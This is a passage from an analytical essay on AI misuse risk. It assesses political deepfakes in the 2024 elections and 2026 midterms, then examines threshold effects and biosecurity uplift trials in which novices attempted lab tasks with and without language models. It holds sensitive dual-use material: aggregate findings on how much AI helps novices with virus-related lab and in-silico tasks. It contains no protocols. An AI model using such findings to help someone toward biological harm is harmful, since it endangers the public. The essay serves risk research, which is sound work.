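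These ratios are better evidence than the number 78 because they don't depend on anyone having found every case. The same people looked for both kinds of fake in the same places. In the American collection, the ratio was seven to one, so AI accounted for one in eight fakes. For AI fakes to have been as common as cheap ones, the fact-checkers would have had to be seven times as likely to catch a cheap fake as an AI one. That is possible if AI fakes are much harder to recognize, but it would be a large gap. One in eight also overstates what AI added, since some of the propagandists who used it would otherwise have made a cheap fake.

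The cost estimates are rougher. Kapoor and Narayanan made them themselves, after publicly predicting that AI would matter little, and "similar content" leaves room for judgment. Still, a few hundred dollars is a believable price for one doctored picture or a short recording, and it is trivial for a national campaign.

### Two notorious recordings

Shortly before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received a robocall in which a voice like President Joe Biden's told them not to vote. As Tuquero recounts, a street magician from New Orleans had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, but a jury acquitted the consultant in 2025. Within days of the calls, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls.

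Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it almost as easily. It's also unclear whether the call kept anyone at home, since voters would have had to believe that the president was phoning to ask them not to vote. Using AI instead of an impersonator saved the consultant a few hundred dollars at most, while getting caught brought a $6 million fine. Nobody is known to have repeated the trick that year, and the fine is a more plausible reason than the price of audio.

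A recording from Slovakia is harder to dismiss. It appeared two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, during a legally required pause in campaigning that made it difficult to rebut. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake. Šimečka's party then lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five percentage points, and some commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik disputed that in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), arguing that the attention paid to the technology had obscured other causes, including Slovak voters' distrust of institutions and politicians' own role in spreading falsehoods. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody measured how many voters the recording swayed. A skilled impersonator could probably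 have done as much damage, which would mean that AI added little marginal risk.

### Other counts and what they cover

The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a British research group, tracked AI content through several elections and confirmed 16 viral cases in the UK general election of July 2024 and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that AI had measurably changed a result, but said this was partly because of a lack of data on how such content affects voters.

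Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during the 2024 elections. This is consistent with the seven-to-one ratio, because Meta's total included misinformation on every subject, most of it unrelated to AI or elections. The figure is weak evidence about private groups and encrypted chats, where fact-checkers see mainly what users choose to send them.

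Researchers at Purdue University built a database of political deepfakes. Most of the incidents were satire, followed by attempts to damage somebody's reputation and then entertainment. According to *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024), the researchers started from news stories about prominent deepfakes and followed links to other articles and posts, mostly American and in English. They left out audio at first to keep the project manageable, so neither the Biden robocall nor the Slovak recording would have qualified. Satire may also be overrepresented, because a joke that everyone recognizes as fake is much easier to find than a successful deception.

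Ordinary people seem to have seen more political deepfakes than these short lists suggest. In *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a survey of the British public, 34.1 percent of respondents said they had seen deepfakes of politicians, and 8.1 percent said they had made a deepfake of some kind. Because people misremember, the researchers also asked about invented deepfakes that had never circulated. The survey doesn't contradict the databases, because the same few viral clips could have reached a third of the public.

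### Why creators held back

If convincing fakes had become nearly free, it is surprising that so few people made them, whatever the alternatives cost. To look for an explanation, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India for a total of 64 hours for *Generative Propaganda*. In Taiwan, around the time of the January 2024 election, they spoke to "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India, just after that year's election, they also spoke to creators, including influencers, political consultants and founders of AI companies.

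They sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was flattering or hostile.

| | Obviously AI | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fakes", such as a speech that the candidate has had dubbed into other languages |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as a filter that gives users an angry candidate's face | "Deep fakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial remarks |

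Defenders in both places had expected mainly hostile, hidden fakes, but saw relatively few. The Indian creators wanted to persuade people and found they could do so without fooling anyone. One consultant deliberately made an image of a candidate look like a cartoon, reasoning that people who accept the message "do not care whether the image is real".

Making the AI obvious also kept creators out of trouble. An influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest. The founder of one AI company began putting a visible watermark on everything after a deepfake of an actress caused a scandal and India's prime minister called for a ban. Several founders said they had turned down unethical requests for fear of legal trouble, and others feared for their reputations. The head of a social media marketing firm said the industry was so small that anyone caught doing something shady would not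 get more work.

Daepp and colleagues present this explanation as a rival to those based on cost, quality and distribution, including Kapoor and Narayanan's. The two accounts are more compatible than that suggests, but each leaves something out. Cheap substitutes explain why a propagandist willing to deceive didn't need AI, but not why people who already had the tools open held back. Fear of the law and of disgrace explains that, but India's defamation law also covers hand-edited videos, and cheap fakes there were about ten times as common as deepfakes. Something must have made AI fakes seem riskier than ordinary ones. The bad publicity around the word "deepfake" is a good candidate, and if that is the reason, people may become less hesitant as the publicity fades.

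The interviews are also weak evidence about anonymous creators, because people who agree to talk to researchers, in many cases under their own names, have reputations to protect. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that legal and reputational risks do little to restrain anonymous accounts or operators abroad. They also know of no public online community for political deepfakes like the ones where people trade sexual deepfakes or fraud tools, so researchers can't watch a forum to learn what the anonymous creators are doing.

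### The case for weak demand

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that better technology won't change much because misinformation mostly works on people who already agree with it. They are less skeptical of claims that suit them, and some will knowingly spread false ones. That is why video game clips can pass as war footage. People on the other side are hard to convince even with a realistic fake. Extra misinformation therefore competes for the attention of the same partisans, who already consume a lot of it.

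Some evidence from 2024 supports this. Herbert Chang, a Dartmouth College social scientist who studied political images that year, told Tuquero that AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes and that accounts with large followings used AI less. Trump repeatedly said in speeches that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and in October more than half of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about noncitizens voting. The poll doesn't show that his speeches caused the concern, but a politician with a huge audience evidently had little to gain from a fabricated video.

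Kapoor and Narayanan think the argument applies best to polarized countries with close races, where the main parties can reach voters about equally well and voters already get as much misinformation as they want. It should be weaker in a primary, where voters choose among candidates from their own party and may know little about any of them, and in a local race that no newspaper covers.

### Objections to the reassuring reading

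In a comment on Kapoor and Narayanan's blog post, a reader who also contributes to WIRED called the conclusion "misleadingly simplistic." The reader objected that the tracker contained only content that people knew to be AI-generated, and said that people make AI content every day that nobody recognizes. Kapoor and Narayanan partly anticipate this in a footnote, where they grant that a total of 78 could mean either that deepfakes were a smaller problem than people expected or that many were missing from the count. They also mention a list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, with 133 entries going back to September 2023.

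Both lists would probably miss a fake that circulated only in private chats, so their similar totals are less reassuring than they seem. The ratio of cheap fakes to AI fakes answers the objection better, but it doesn't account for fakes that fact-checkers mistook for genuine.

The tracker also captures text poorly. Daepp and colleagues describe "AIPasta", in which operators have a chatbot reword one message many times so that a coordinated campaign looks like many independent people. An Indian influencer explained that posts with identical captions get caught as spam, while varied ones don't. In experiments, people were more likely to take the reworded posts for a real consensus. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters to traditional ones used to help defenders recognize foreign accounts, but AI removes many of those mistakes. None of this requires a fake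 video, and the operators use AI to avoid being noticed.

The test of deceptive intent also misses propaganda that is openly artificial. In Indonesia, AI-generated cartoons softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that this was a small step in a long tradition, that such cartoons would cost very little even without AI, and that their effect depends on whether the press is free to offer other accounts. That is a fair reply about marginal risk, but it doesn't show that the cartoons were harmless.

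Deepfakes can do damage in ways other than changing votes. When people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake, which is called the liar's dividend. Trump falsely claimed that a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-generated. Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported his offensive comments on a pornography forum. Walker and colleagues mention that an accusation that a video was a deepfake helped bring about a coup in Gabon. Kapoor and Narayanan call the liar's dividend a real danger but leave it outside their analysis. Cheap substitutes don't reduce this harm much, since the excuse works only because the public knows what AI can do.

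Finally, the study compares only the cost of making a single fake. It doesn't measure how well the fake persuades or how much it would cost to make ten thousand different ones. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which viewers rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos. This shows that a good deepfake can influence people. But marginal risk depends on whether a deepfake persuades better than a cheap fake with the same message, and a comparison with real videos doesn't show that.

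### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in the next national elections in the United States, the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. Its count for the midterms grew quickly between *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) in May and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) in September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the October figures, and *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a total from after the election.

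| Period | AI ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 campaigns | Not given | Under $50,000 |
| 2026 midterms, to late May | 33 | About $20 million |
| To early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| To October 11 | 220 | Over $137 million |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million |

Candidates and party organizations ran these ads under their own names. In March the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, talking to the camera for more than a minute. CNN's Daniel Dale quoted an assessment of the video as "hyper-realistic" apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, later ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. More than 70 percent of the AI ads counted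 by October did not disclose that they used AI.

Some of the increase comes from how researchers counted. The Wesleyan group's analysis of AI ads was new in 2026, and it included ads that used AI only to enhance an image or replace stock footage of a handshake. The group calls its figures an undercount, because viewers often can't tell whether an ad used AI and no federal law requires campaigns to disclose it. But neither problem could plausibly explain a rise of more than 3,000 times.

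Campaigns made little use of AI ads in 2024 but had taken them up two years later, so their absence in 2024 was poor evidence that campaigns had no use for them. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that campaigns had been slow to adopt AI video because they worried about ethics and about how their own voters would react. Republicans overcame these worries sooner, which Ridout attributed to their party's friendlier attitude to AI, and by October they accounted for 88 percent of the spending. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reported a survey of campaign consultants in which 20 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats said it would be ethical to make an ad entirely with AI without telling the public. In the United States, at least, the kind of restraint that Daepp and colleagues had seen among Indian creators was partly an adoption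 lag.

Spending totals measure how much campaigns used AI, but not how many votes the ads moved or whether they did much harm. Before the vote, Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) presented the ads as alarming. Strategists and experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the ads were effective, but campaign strategists have an interest in saying that advertising works. A commercial study covered in Greenwood's *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (2026) found that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. Some of the election ads were not meant to fool anyone, such as the cartoonish, meme-like ones for a candidate in Los Angeles described in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026).

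The totals support one part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. By October, campaigns had spent an average of about $620,000 to show each AI ad. Even if a human-made version would have cost $20,000 more to produce, AI would have saved only about 3 percent of the total cost of making and showing the ad, because it had not made ads cheaper to show. Many of these ads probably replaced attack ads that campaigns would have run anyway. If so, a huge rise in the use of AI could come with a much smaller rise in harm.

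Other harms are harder to dismiss. Zelly Martin, who studies communication at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact (2026) that candidates would have to spend more time answering false stories and less on their own message. Ridout worried that voters would stop believing anything. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a meeting of researchers held days before the midterms, where survey results showed that election officials worried AI content would undermine trust in elections. Officials regard that trust as their most valuable asset, and it could decline even if no single deepfake changed a result.

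Some of the reassuring measurements from 2024 have also become harder to repeat. The Express Tribune reports that Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users. Meta's figure of less than 1 percent depended on fact-checkers' ratings, so a low figure for 2026 might only mean that fewer professionals were checking. Precautions may also have contributed to the quiet in 2024, when AI companies refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of candidates. Safeguards were still uneven two years later. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports tests in which chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated media, even when they had created it.

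### What should hold for better generators

Demand for deepfakes should mostly stay weak as the technology improves, because it is limited by people's time and loyalties. A more realistic video doesn't give voters more time or make them trust a party they dislike. If an election passes without a wave of successful deepfakes after a new video model comes out, weak demand is a good explanation, and it gives some reason to expect the same in the next election.

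Chatbots may be an exception, because people go to them with questions and want to hear the answers, while a propagandist's video has to compete for attention. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Data that Jonathan Nagler of New York University presented at the meeting showed that users asked for facts much more often than for advice on how to vote. In a separate audit, most of the chatbots answered questions about voting times, places, methods and eligibility accurately about 92 to 95 percent of the time. But if many more people came to rely on chatbots, a biased one could mislead people who weren't looking for misinformation.

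The cost comparison is less likely to last, because it covers one fake shown to everyone. Making 10,000 different videos for 10,000 small groups of voters would cost $3 million without AI, at $300 each, but only $10,000 at the $1 that the New Hampshire audio cost. In India, Daepp and colleagues found consultants already tailoring videos to the caste and occupation of their audience, which they call "precision propaganda". A conversation that adapts to each voter's replies would be even harder to replace with cheap labor, since every voter would need a person to talk to.

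Tailored messages would add much risk only if they persuaded people noticeably better than a single message for everyone, and propagandists would still have to deliver them. The 2024 elections provide little evidence on either point, because hardly anyone seems to have tried tailoring messages on a large scale. The quiet of 2024 should substantially lower the estimated risk that one realistic deepfake will decide a national election, but barely change the estimated risk from mass personalized persuasion.

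## Threshold effects and the biosecurity uplift trials

In 2024 almost anyone could make a political deepfake, but few people had much use for one. The quiet period for biological weapons, by contrast, may exist because the few people who would like to cause mass deaths find the work too difficult. If so, harm could stay near zero through several generations of AI models, then rise steeply once a model can get someone through the whole job. This pattern is a threshold effect, and where it exists, a series of harmless releases is poor evidence that the next one will be harmless.

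Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the resources they already had. Researchers can measure it without waiting for an attack. They set people a harmless task that calls for skills similar to those needed for an attack, give half of them AI, and count how many in each group succeed.

### Tasks with several steps

Suppose a project has five steps, a person has the same chance p of getting through each one, and failure at any step ends the project. The chance of finishing is p^5, which is 3 percent when p is 0.5, 17 percent when it is 0.7 and 59 percent when it is 0.9. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds about 14 percentage points, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 42.

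The table applies this to a crime that people attempt 20 times a year on average, using the formula exp(−λT) for the chance of a year without a success.

| Chance at each step | Chance of finishing | Successes to expect in a year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 11.8 | 0.000007 |

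If a series of models raised the chance of completing each of five steps from 0.1 to 0.3, attackers would be 243 times as likely to finish. A year without a successful attack would still be 95 percent likely, so anyone counting successful attacks would probably notice no change. Another improvement of the same size, to 0.5 at each step, would lead to a success about every 19 months.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, so success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. But people differ in skill, so someone who gets through the first step is probably more capable than average and more likely to get through the second. In the extreme case, half of all attackers succeed at every step and the rest fail at every step. The average chance of success at each step is still 0.5, but half of the attackers finish instead of 3 percent. Overall success then rises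 in proportion to p, with no threshold effect. Most real projects probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of finishing. Someone who can try each step three times, with a 50 percent chance each time, gets through a step 87.5 percent of the time and finishes all five 51 percent of the time. But AI has to help with the hardest step to make finishing likely. If it raises the chance of success to 90 percent on four steps but leaves the last at 5 percent, the chance of finishing is still only about 3 percent.

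### Searching for an unknown threshold

Even people who are sure that a dangerous level of capability exists usually don't know where it is. Suppose there are ten levels, and the threshold is equally likely to be at any of them. The chance that the first level is dangerous is 1 in 10. If developers pass four levels safely, six remain, and the chance that the next one is dangerous rises to 1 in 6.

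Now suppose someone also thinks there is an even chance that none of the ten levels is dangerous. Each level then starts with a 5 percent chance of being the threshold. Finding the first four levels safe rules out 20 percent of the original probability, leaving 80 percent. The chance that there is no threshold in the range is now 50/80, or 62.5 percent, and the chance that the next level is dangerous is 5/80, or 6.25 percent.

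| Levels passed safely | No threshold in the range | Threshold somewhere ahead | Threshold at the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Four | 62.5% | 37.5% | 6.25% |
| Nine | 91% | 9% | 9% |

So a quiet period can lower the estimated total risk while raising the estimated risk of the next release. In that case, critics are right that the warnings have become less credible, even though the next release is riskier than the first one was.

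The rise from 5 to 6.25 percent is small, and it assumes that every level started with the same probability of being the threshold. Alexander's patient, taking ever larger doses of an untested drug, had reason to think the later doses were at least as risky as the first. Someone who thought the early levels were the most dangerous should become less worried about the next step. If the first level had a 25 percent chance of being the threshold and the second 12.5 percent, passing the first safely would raise the second's chance to 16.7 percent, still below the 25 percent risk of the first step.

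Releases also differ in how many levels they advance. After four safe levels, a model that advances three levels at once has a 19 percent chance of crossing the threshold. A level counts as safe only if any harm would have shown by now. If each model past the threshold has a 50 percent chance of causing harm that someone notices, there is still about a 5.5 percent chance after four quiet levels that developers have already crossed it.

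### Trials of planning on paper

The first trials asked people to write plans and did not test laboratory skills. In a study published in 2024, the research organization RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (P = 0.64) and tested models from the summer of 2023. Also in 2024, OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With the model, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

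These two studies are now mostly of historical interest. The models they tested are several generations old, and the RAND trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. People who still cite the studies as evidence that AI gives would-be attackers no help are relying on null results from much weaker models.

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger planning trial with 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, about 140 of them for biology. Some wrote plans with the internet alone, some also had a model that was not yet public, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The model gave no "material uplift" in biology, which Gupta and colleagues described as the area with the least uplift of the four. They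 found material uplift only for radiological plans, and a later version of the model with added safeguards no longer exceeded the threshold for material uplift.

Their strict definition of material uplift required at least one measure of plan quality to improve by a tenth of its scale or more. The improvement also had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. A model that was moderately helpful in biology could fail this test. The experts rated 19 percent of the AI-assisted biology work as equal to expert instruction or better, so the model evidently had a fair amount of relevant knowledge. But nobody had carried out the plans they were judging, and a plan that looks good to a grader may fail when its writer tries it.

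### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in which novices did the laboratory work themselves. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

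Of the 153 participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters turned off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson on language models first. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Participants received goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete all three.

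| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur about 76 percent of the time (P = 0.759). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

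Still, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, and it fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025), but one such result is not very surprising when several tasks are tested without correcting for the number of tests. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

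Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got in each task after the warm-up, including those who never finished. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked. They estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. They separately pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The most reasonable reading is that mid-2025 models probably helped a little.

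### What nine completions can show

The trial had too few completions to detect anything but a large effect on the main outcome. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, but only 6.6 percent of the internet group did. At that rate, they calculated a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17 percent. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

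Applying Bayes' rule to the nine completions is more informative than calling the result "not significant". If AI doubled the odds, a 4–5 split between the groups would be 0.42 times as likely as if AI had no effect. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling from 50 to 30 percent. If the choice is instead between a tripling and no effect, the likelihood ratio is 0.16, and the chance of a tripling should fall from 50 to 14 percent. The trial was therefore fairly strong evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one.

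Many experts had expected a large effect. For the companion study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey's forecast was that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it.

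Whether the trial refuted that forecast depends on how we measure the effect. The forecast gain of 15 percentage points is well above the trial's interval for the difference, which ends at 6.9. But the forecast also implies that AI makes people 2.25 times as likely to finish, which is within the interval for the ratio, which ends at 2.62. For a rare crime, the ratio is often more useful, because a model that doubles each attacker's chance of success doubles the expected number of successful attacks, even if that chance was tiny. Forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish, but their estimate of how much AI multiplies a novice's chances may have been closer.

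The results also allow a rough test of the independence assumption. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each task. Multiplying the three success rates gives predicted completion rates of 2.0 percent for the AI group and 1.2 percent for the internet group. The actual rates were 5.2 and 6.6 percent. Part of the difference comes from the trial's rules, which required progress in cell culture before virus production. But of the nine people in the internet group who produced the virus, five also completed the cloning, compared with 18 percent of the whole group, so people who were good at one task were evidently more likely to be good at another. Harm from this kind of work may therefore start sooner and rise less steeply than p^5 would predict, because a capable minority can finish while the average person is still far from being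 able to.

Five novices completed all three tasks in eight weeks with only the internet for help, which makes the trial less reassuring. They had advantages that an attacker would lack, including a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they were making a virus that is simpler to produce than many others. The tasks were also separate exercises that they didn't have to combine into one project. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, which the trial's rules forbade.

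### Large gains at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. The team came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

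Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to more than 17 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41 percent, novices without it 10 percent, and experts without it 31 percent. The AI users beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

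On one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, the AI users scored 53 percent and the others 58 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone working on it received the most important scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the need to search for information, where AI might have helped most. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is hard to interpret.

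The two trials used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the contrast probably comes more from the tasks than from the AI. Keeping cells alive requires not only the knowledge needed to answer questions about cell culture but also tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practicing or watching someone else. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

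A smaller laboratory trial favored AI more, but it is weak evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a harmless three-day task with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favor would occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five AI users had finished, but the paper's figures for the other group are inconsistent and imply either two or three. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which could have hidden some of AI's advantage.

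Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy and recommended choosing one that almost nobody can finish without AI. But if almost nobody finishes with AI either, as in Active Site's trial, the main result depends on a handful of people. Tracking each stage of the task, as both teams suggest, is a better solution, because a model can help people get further before it helps anyone finish.

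### Wrong advice and unskilled users

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND, reexamined the trial's cloning task using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that the novices failed for a reason other than a lack of hands-on skill, which better chatbots could do little to fix.

Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the bench. But many had requested extra pieces along with the correct ones, and the notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their final attempt. Another four chose the right pieces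 but the wrong method. That left 29 people with a workable approach, so up to 41 percent of those who could have succeeded did so, rather than 21 percent.

The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41 percent of them had finished, about a third of the AI group would have completed the cloning instead of 16 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable approach were probably more capable than the rest. Bad advice from the models also doesn't explain why the internet group, which had no AI, did about as well as the AI group. Still, the findings suggest that the models' shortcomings were part of the barrier and have since become smaller.

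SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because some forms of misuse need only basic skills. The cell culture results give this some support, since more than half of the internet group managed a task that researchers had expected tacit knowledge to make hard.

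Another objection to the trial is that its participants underused their AI. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 percent and the AI-assisted novices scored 25 percent. People could therefore gain more from the same model by learning when to trust it.

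Hong and colleagues accept that this could have happened, and say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Their data give the objection only limited support. People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit, and heavy use may partly reflect people being stuck. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users lost confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

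These findings plausibly explain why amateurs did not make biological weapons with the models of mid-2025. Most novices could not do the work, and AI did not change that much. The findings are better evidence about those models than the absence of attacks, which would have been likely even if the models had helped a great deal. The quiet period should not reassure us much about later models, because some of the mistakes that held novices back are gone.

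### Novices or experts

Some critics think these trials are wrong to study novices, because experts should benefit from a new model first. An expert knows what to ask, notices wrong answers and can act on correct ones. If governments wait to act until novices succeed in a trial, experts may already have been getting dangerous help for a long time. Past attackers were often trained scientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to develop biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior American biodefense researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

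The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but an expected 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 with a doctorate in biology.

The five-step formula can show when each group matters more. If experts have a 0.9 chance of success at each step and everyone who is willing makes one attempt, the expected number of successes by experts is 0.2 × 0.59, or about 0.12. If novices have a 0.1 chance at each step, the 300 of them account for only 0.003 expected successes, and nearly all the danger comes from experts. If AI raises the novices' chance at each step to 0.3, they account for 0.73, about six times as much as the experts. The numbers are invented, and scientists may not be as likely as other people to want to kill. But the example shows how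 both sides can be right, since experts are the more likely attackers while the work is very hard, and novices can overtake them while each novice's chance of success is still well below 1 percent.

The evidence on experts comes from desk work. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists gained more from AI than the students did. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans for a catastrophic scenario with AI than with the internet alone, scoring 0.64 against 0.37, although no plan was fully workable. At least eleven relevant uplift trials had appeared by mid-2026, but apparently none had tested experienced biologists in a laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps. Someone with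 two years of biology may be in a similar position, but the large trials have mostly excluded such people by design.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, responded to many of these criticisms in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He agrees that the trial directly tested only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach, and wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. Those trials will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. Experts also vary far more than novices do, so a small trial could end up comparing two very unequal groups. One proposed solution is to have each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, and compare the results.

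Righetti also argues that the novice trial was useful despite its limits. Its result led several experts to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, and it established how well novices do without AI, which people had disputed. If a later trial finds a gain of 15 percentage points, researchers will have a baseline to compare it with. Righetti does not think a trial should override all other evidence, because it may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools built around the same model.

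### Keeping up with new models

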